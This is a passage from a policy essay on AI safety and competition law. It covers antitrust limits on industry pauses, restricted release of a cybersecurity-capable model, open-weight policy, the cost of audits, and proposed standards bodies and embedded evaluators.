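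The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The two requests are less contradictory than they seem, because either a law or a pact between companies could stop one company from gaining while the others wait. But a law would make the exemption largely unnecessary because, as Felstead points out, obeying a legal requirement to stop is not a conspiracy.

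### What competitors may already agree on

American courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including price-fixing and limits on output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The table combines Felstead's analysis with that in Hovenkamp's *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026).

| What the companies do | Probable treatment under US antitrust law |
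|---|---|
| Each decides by itself to slow down | Lawful, since there is no agreement |
| They write safety standards through a fair process | Usually lawful under the rule of reason |
| Each hires the same auditor, whose tests can trigger a pause | Uncertain, but easier to defend than a direct pact |
| They agree when to stop developing or releasing models | Courts may condemn it outright |
| They obey a law that requires a pause | Lawful |

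A pause needs firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for cheating, all of which help to prove that an illegal agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence, since in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials do not.

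Standards are much safer legally. About 600 private organisations set them in the United States, for products from refrigerators to building materials. Hovenkamp says courts nearly always approve reasonable standard-setting processes, but they have punished abuses. In the Allied Tube case, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electric cables, organised a vote in a fire-safety association to keep plastic conduit out of its code, regardless of the plastic product's merits. Developers of closed models could use a standards body against open-weight models in the same way.

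Professional codes are another possible route. LawAI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* explains that courts may treat a code more leniently if it corrects a market failure and doesn't directly affect prices or output. A code for AI engineers on reporting dangerous test results might qualify, but a limit on the speed of development would not.

Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Felstead reports that the two agencies have opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, wants the guidance to cover joint standards and safety testing. Most of the antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many welcomed guidance.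 One noted that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

Others want Congress to act. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to protect legitimate work on security risks, and an essay in Lawfare suggests copying the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Such protection seems reasonable for test results and incident reports, which companies can exchange without agreeing on when to release anything. But Congress would do better to set any limit on pace itself than to let competitors negotiate one.

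EU law also bans anticompetitive agreements, but Article 101(3) of the EU treaty exempts those that bring benefits shared by consumers, if the restrictions are indispensable and competition remains. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines how developers could cooperate on safety within these rules.

### Restricted release

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released the same model as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

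In cybersecurity, restricted release mainly gives defenders time. Suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and attackers will have an equally good open model in six months, roughly the gap that Barry reported. If approved organisations repair 150 flaws a month, only 100 will remain by then. If the approved list leaves out many small software makers and repairs run at only 50 a month, 700 will remain.

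Approving more organisations also raises the risk that an attacker gains access. If each approved organisation has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting an attacker misuse its account, the chance that at least one does is 22 per cent with 50 organisations and 92 per cent with 500. Giving defenders early access helps less in biology, because developing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a program, so keeping the capability away from attackers matters more there.

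Restricted release favours large organisations, which have staff to complete applications and a record that makes approval easy. It also favours the developer, whose own employees can use the unrestricted model. A start-up that sells security software might have to request access from a company that plans to sell a competing product, and Anthropic's treatment of Windsurf shows that a model maker may take competition into account. An independent panel could reduce this conflict of interest by judging applications against published criteria within a fixed time. It could also reserve places for small hospitals, volunteer programmers and academic laboratories, which may need protection most.

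### Open weights as a policy choice

A developer can block users of a closed model, add safeguards to it or withdraw it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer has this control over the copies, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. But outside researchers can examine an open-weight model without asking permission, and no supplier can cut off its users.

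Developers can make open models safer before release. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues reported in 2025 that removing text related to biological weapons from a small model's training data made it much harder for others to teach the model that knowledge later, with no measurable loss of unrelated abilities. But the model could still use dangerous information supplied in a request. Filtering is also less promising for cyberattacks, because finding a software flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

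An American ban on open weights would probably harm competition more than it helped safety. Amazon could no longer publish models such as Ergo, but Chinese models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available to attackers. An international agreement could do more for safety, though China would have to give up one of its best ways of competing with American companies.

A temporary delay for models that fail a test for dangerous capabilities would be less drastic, but three more months of lag would let the best closed model handle tasks about 2.5 times as long as the best open one can (2^(7.4/5.5)), up from 1.74 times. Closed developers could then charge a premium for more kinds of work. The delay should therefore apply only to models that fail the test, and end once defenders have had time to prepare.

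### Who can afford an audit?

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

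Safety costs are mostly fixed, so they weigh more heavily on small companies. If an audit and a safety team cost $50 million a year, they would take less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million.

Compliance costs are a much smaller obstacle at the frontier. For a company that spends $1 billion on training a model, another $50 million raises fixed costs by 5 per cent. In the formula for the number of firms a market can support, n = √(S/F) − 1, where S is the size of the market and F is each firm's fixed costs, this lowers n + 1 by about 2.4 per cent, which would rarely remove a competitor. The cost of computing power keeps far more companies away from the frontier than the cost of audits would. Compliance costs become a serious barrier mainly when the same duties apply to companies that train much cheaper models.

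Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, shows how rules can help large suppliers. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers soon after it took effect in 2018. Concentration among suppliers rose 17 per cent because websites were more likely to drop small ones. Both changes had faded by the end of that year, so an early rise in concentration does not always last.

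The accord's commitments are voluntary and bind only the companies that signed, but they could still become a condition of doing business. Hovenkamp notes that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet a private standard, and a bank's insurer might insist on an audited model. A small developer would then need an auditor even though no law required one. If only a few firms can audit models, the six companies may already have hired most of them.

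### Designs that might serve both aims

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting up their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). FINRA's rules need government approval, which another Lawfare essay treats as central to the model. But the new body would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

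The authority would support testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors and decide which models need evaluation, according to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably be outside the first round but could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry fear that these developers will have little say in writing the standards.

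Hanley and Rao propose a broadly representative standards body under government supervision, according to a summary by the Open Markets Institute. This is the better design because developers of open models, customers and independent scientists could object to a standard that served only the founders, and officials could reject it. A supervised body would be slower and would depend on officials who understand the technology and want to use their powers. It should also keep companies' release dates and prices out of its meetings, since it can set a safety test without knowing either.

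If duties increased with capability, most small developers, such as a company with a modest model for legal work, would need no expensive audit. The threshold has to be a fixed level of dangerous capability, because a rule for "the three best models" would stop applying to a dangerous model as soon as three better ones appeared. But smaller developers will reach a fixed threshold within months, as they catch up with the leaders' earlier capabilities. A levy on the largest companies could help pay for their audits. At 0.5 per cent of revenue, Anthropic alone would contribute about $325 million a year, enough for six of the $50 million programmes in the earlier example.

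Independent evaluators could check developers without requiring them to coordinate with one another. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that sometimes work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Evaluators who have access only at a developer's invitation have to worry about whether they will be invited back. A law could give them a right of entry, a duty to report dangers to a regulator and a source of income that the developer doesn't control. It would also have to stop them from passing one company's plans to another, because that could help competitors collude.

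With those powers, evaluators could cover many developers at a modest cost. Placing ten at each of thirty companies would take 300 people, or $150 million a year if each cost $500,000. Finding 300 qualified people may be harder than paying them, but training more evaluators would be a better response than having fewer developers.
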